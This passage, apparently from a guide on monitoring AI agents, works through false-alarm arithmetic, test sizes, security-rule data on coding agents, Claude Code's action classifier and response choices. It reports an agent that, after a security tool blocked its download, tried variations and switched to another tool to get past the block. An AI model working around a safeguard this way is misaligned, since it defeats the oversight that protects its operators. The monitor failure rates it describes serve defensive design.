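Suppose a monitor checks about 10,000 sessions a day and detects about 67% of attacks, like Uber's ADR. Suppose also that one session a day is an attack and that the monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions. It will then raise about 100 false alarms a day (9,999 × 0.01) and an average of 0.67 true ones, so only one alert in 150 is real. In a month, analysts will read 3,000 false alarms to find 20 attacks, and the monitor will miss another 10.

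| Monitor | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.67 | 100 | 0.7% |
| Finds every attack | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Flags 0.1% of harmless sessions | 0.67 | 10 | 6% |
| Flags 0.01% of harmless sessions | 0.67 | 1 | 40% |

When attacks are rare, each tenfold cut in the false alarm rate greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, while perfect detection barely raises it. Axelsson (1999) reached this conclusion in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. If a monitor detected every intrusion and flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore every alarm.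 He assumed the inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare threat.

Fatigue also violates the cost rule's assumption that every false alarm does equal harm. The hundredth false alarm of the day does more harm than the first if it makes an analyst skim the next real alert.

The number of decisions a monitor makes matters as much as its error rate. Erbacher applied a false-alarm rate of 0.37% to individual packets on a large network and got about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. A monitor should therefore combine its evidence and raise one alert per session or incident.

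Comparing products by "false alarm rate" requires knowing how each one defines the term. Erbacher found that some papers used it for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, others used it for the share of alarms that are false, and some counted missed attacks. In the example above, the first measure is 1% and the second is over 99%. ADR's two published figures also use these different measures. It flagged none of 260 harmless benchmark tasks (the first measure), and 49% of its alerts at Uber were false (the second).

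Far more than one in 150 of ADR's alerts at Uber were correct because real incidents were more common there. Li and colleagues explain that leaks of credentials and other data occur fairly often in production, while other attacks are extremely rare. Nearly every alert in one category, such as lateral movement, can therefore be false even when a high share of alerts overall are real.

### What no false alarms in 260 tasks can prove

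ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but at 95% confidence its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.1%. A monitor that flags a share q of harmless tasks has a (1 − q)^260 chance of raising no false alarms on 260 of them, and that chance is 5% when q is about 1.1%. At Uber's volume, that rate would produce more than 110 false alarms a day.

The same formula gives the size of test that a company needs.

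| False-alarm rate to rule out | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and resemble the company's own work. Ten variations on one task provide less evidence than ten different tasks.

A monitor with a good overall score can still fail at the threshold chosen for it. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activity, and one had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. AUROC measures ranking across all cases, but a company that can handle very few alerts depends on the ranking of the highest-scoring ones. Two monitors with thresholds set for 10% false alarms flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases in the test.

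### What ordinary agents set off

The harmless sessions in these calculations include a lot of activity that security rules flag as an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports which of the company's detection rules AI coding agents triggered on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Blocking rules stop an action, and silent rules only record it. The shares count machines, so an agent that triggers the same rule repeatedly doesn't inflate them.

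| Blocking rules | Share | Silent rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential Access | 56.2% | Evasion | 38.5% |
| Execution | 28.8% | Command and Control | 34.0% |
| "Disrupt" | 4.1% | Execution | 11.1% |
| All others | 10.9% | All others | 16.4% |

"Disrupt" is Sophos's label for a protection that blocked little-known programs in these cases. None of the programs Sophos examined appeared malicious. The largest groups all fall outside this monitor's four categories.

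One rule, which detects programs that decrypt the passwords and login cookies stored by a web browser, produced 42.6% of the credential-access blocks. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was operating a browser with GStack, a popular set of add-on skills, and the skill it used ran a PowerShell command that decrypted the browser's data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks blocking it was right, because password-stealing malware performs the same operation.

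In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos blocked it, and the agent tried several variations over ten minutes. Three seconds after the last one, it switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked. Changing tools after a block used to be a good sign of a human attacker, because a simple script would have failed and stopped, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

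The rule that blocked certutil is called "Lateral_1b", although nothing in this case moved between machines. A monitor that assigned threat categories by rule name would have classified a software download as lateral movement.

Sophos would tune some rules to allow for known, legitimate agents. It has already tuned a rule, more than five years old, that looks for a text-formatting trick that once helped malicious PowerShell commands avoid detection, because agents now write PowerShell in a similar style. Sophos would keep the rules against decrypting browser credentials, listing the passwords that Windows stores, writing to the startup folder, and cycling through download tools, because these actions are risky whoever performs them.

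That division is sensible, but tuning can exempt too much. If a company exempts everything that Claude Code starts, an attacker who hijacks Claude Code is exempt too. An exemption should specify the skill, the command and, where there is one, the destination.

Sophos calls the data a short first look. They come from one vendor, and Sophos doesn't report how many machines or agent sessions it observed. The shares therefore show which rules agents trigger but not how often, and they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

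### How quickly each threat needs a response

Data exfiltration and resource abuse could have the same risk score and still need very different responses. A 40-megabyte upload takes about three seconds on a 100-megabit connection, and nobody can take the data back afterwards. Eight misused GPUs, at an illustrative $3 an hour each, waste $4 in ten minutes.

| Category | When the monitor has to act | First response |
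|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Before the transfer starts | Hold the transfer |
| Privilege escalation | Before the agent uses the new rights | Hold the change, or reverse it and cancel any new tokens |
| Lateral movement | Before the login, or failing that before the next one | Hold the login, or disable the credential |
| Resource abuse | Often minutes later | Pause the process or cap its use |

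For some kinds of resource abuse, fixed limits on connections and spending work better than an alert. A flood of requests can disable a shared server within seconds, and some paid services charge a lot for a single call.

For exfiltration, the monitor has to decide before the transfer, using the evidence available by then, as Uber's credential check on prompts does. The slower analysis still helps find the cause and improve the fast check.

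### From logging to termination

*Logging* keeps the evidence without interrupting anyone, but it doesn't stop the action. It suits events that score low or that matter only in combination with later ones.

*Asking the user* can help because the user often knows things that the monitor doesn't, but users also approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

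Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own files. These caveats explain the fall over the session less well. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read questions that are rare and worth answering. A specific question such as "Send payroll.csv to an address outside the company?" is better than a general one such as "Allow this command?"

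*Holding an action* means pausing it until a check finishes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that does this in two stages. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks only what the first one blocked.

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
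| Invented exfiltration attempts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The classifier did worse on deliberately ambiguous administration tasks, where researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich found that it missed 81% of overreaching actions, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

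When Claude Code blocks an action, the session continues. The agent is told the reason and instructed to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user, or terminates the process if no user is present. Letting the agent continue after a block makes false alarms tolerable. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, so ending the session each time would ruin a lot of legitimate work.

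The Codex case shows the weakness of this approach, since an agent may treat a block as another error to work around. The monitor should therefore block the effect, such as downloading and running an outside program, whichever tool the agent uses. Some actions should never be approved. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve exfiltration, so a user who wants such a transfer has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

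*Isolating* an agent means cutting its network access or disabling its credentials while keeping its processes and memory available to investigators. It suits lateral movement because the agent may be seconds away from its next login. On Dana's laptop, it would also cut off Dana unless the agent has its own account. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an automated system for security teams, lists accidentally isolating legitimate users among the main harms of false alarms. Staff should also replace any key the agent has read, because another agent may have a copy.

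*Terminating* the agent is the most certain way to stop it, but it destroys evidence in memory and can leave work half finished. It also doesn't stop jobs that the agent scheduled for later or started on other machines, so staff have to look for those separately.

The cost rule also applies when there are several possible responses. The monitor calculates the expected cost of each and picks the response with the lowest. In this illustrative example, an agent is about to make a transfer that would cost $10,000 if it were a theft. The expected cost of asking the user assumes that users stop 13.6% of thefts, as in Anthropic's experiment.

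| Response | Cost if harmless | Loss left if real | Expected cost at p = 0.1% | At p = 1% | At p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0 | $10,000 | $10 | $100 | $6,000 |
| Ask the user | $2 | $8,640 | $11 | $88 | $5,185 |
| Hold for review | $20 | $1,000 | $21 | $30 | $608 |
| Isolate or terminate | $300 | $500 | $300 | $302 | $420 |

Holding becomes the cheapest response at a probability of about 0.24%, and isolating or terminating becomes the cheapest at about 36%. Asking prevents so little that it is cheapest only in a narrow band just below 0.24%. A company could use its own figures to set a threshold for each response. The thresholds for a long computing job would be quite different.

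### Correcting the agent

A monitor can hand a suspicious agent's next decision to another model instead of stopping the agent. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks with planted instructions in OS-Harm, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop programs.

At each step, ProjGuard takes everything the agent has written so far and converts its words into a list of 2,048 numbers. It then reduces the list to a single number, z, chosen to separate safe runs from unsafe ones as widely as possible. The risk depends on whether z is closer to the average of past safe runs or of past unsafe runs:

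risk = σ(distance from the safe average − distance from the unsafe average)

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and a z halfway between the averages gives 0.5. If the risk exceeds 0.6, a second model receives the task, the history and the current screen, and proposes the next action.

When GPT-5.4 corrected a GPT-5.2 agent at selected steps, the share of unsafe runs fell from 16% to 3%, and task completion rose from 59% to 65%. Calling GPT-5.4 at every step gave 2% unsafe runs and 66% completion, so selective correction worked almost as well. Contreras and colleagues also varied the threshold.

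| Risk threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 66% |

A higher threshold lets more attacks through and interrupts less work, though most of these differences are small enough to be chance.

The correcting model mattered more than the threshold. When GPT-5.2 corrected itself, unsafe runs fell to 4% but completion stayed at 59%, so the extra tasks completed with GPT-5.4 as the corrector probably came from its greater ability. When the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did the correcting, 12% of runs were still unsafe. A company should therefore test the exact pair of agent and correcting model it plans to use.

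The experiment covers only prompt injection. The 784 test runs were variations on the same 50 tasks used to fit ProjGuard, so it may have learned the wording of those tasks. Without refitting, it had a 4% unsafe rate and a 64% completion rate on 50 tasks from another benchmark, RiosWorld. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Contreras and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate or measure how early the alerts came. ProjGuard also reads only what the agent writes, so it might miss a script sending out a file if the agent describes its work innocently.

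Correction is attractive when a false alarm would otherwise interrupt a long task. It should follow a hold rather than replace it, because choosing a better next action can't recover a file that has already been exfiltrated.

### An acceptance test

Before letting a monitor block anything, the company should finalize its thresholds and test it on cases that were not used to build it. The requirements below are illustrative and assume 10,000 sessions a day and one analyst with time for 60 alerts.

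| Test | Cases | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 500 randomly chosen harmless sessions | No false alarms |
| Benign look-alikes | 50 for each category | At most 5 held, none terminated |
| Attacks | 59 for each category | At least 50 detected in each |
| Later data | All cases newer than the training data | The same limits as above |
| Delay | Every detected attack | Exfiltration stopped before any data leaves, mining within 10 minutes |
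| Updates | The whole set again | No category worse than before without a reason |

The test uses 500 ordinary sessions because the analyst can review 60 alerts per 10,000 sessions, or 0.6%. If the monitor raises no false alarms in about 500 sessions, that rules out a higher false alarm rate at 95% confidence. A company that wants the test to allow a few false alarms needs a larger sample.

*Benign look-alikes* need a separate count because they are much more common in the test than in real work. Where possible, they should come from the company's own records. Examples are the approved deployment to 14 new servers, a requested installation, a heavy compile, and a browser skill that decrypts cookies. Each should be paired with an attack that involves the same tools and similar volumes. A monitor that flags both, or neither, isn't using the scope of the task to tell them apart.

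*Results for each category* reveal weaknesses that an overall detection rate can hide, as ADR's did with permission abuse. Small samples can also make a monitor look better than it is. ADR detected all five attempts to bypass security controls, but a monitor with a true detection rate of just 55% would do the same one time in twenty. If a monitor detects 59 out of 59, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%.

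Testing on *later data* shows whether the monitor still works when conditions change. A company could train it on sessions up to June, set the thresholds on July's, and test on August's. Canale's tuned rules, which missed most attacks of new types, would have looked excellent in a test on old data. Having outsiders write some of the attacks and keep them secret also helps. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its classifier, then strengthened it and let Apollo test it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed.

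*Delay* is the time from the agent's action to the response, and the company should report the slow cases as well as the average. A sensor that collects records once an hour adds about 30 minutes on average and up to 60 at worst, which may be acceptable for cryptocurrency mining. An alert that arrives after an upload has finished should count as a missed exfiltration, even if its category is correct. The company should also test how quickly people respond by triggering an alert on a Saturday night and timing how long someone takes to act.

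*Retests* are necessary after any change to the agent's model, the monitor's model, the prompts or the tools. Li and colleagues fix the versions of ADR's models and prompts, and rerun both of its benchmarks before changing either. Results should be compared case by case, because a better total can hide new failures. For example, Anthropic's strengthened classifier missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier version had caught. If those had all been attempts to send out customer records, the company would have had good reason to keep the old version until it had fixed the new one.
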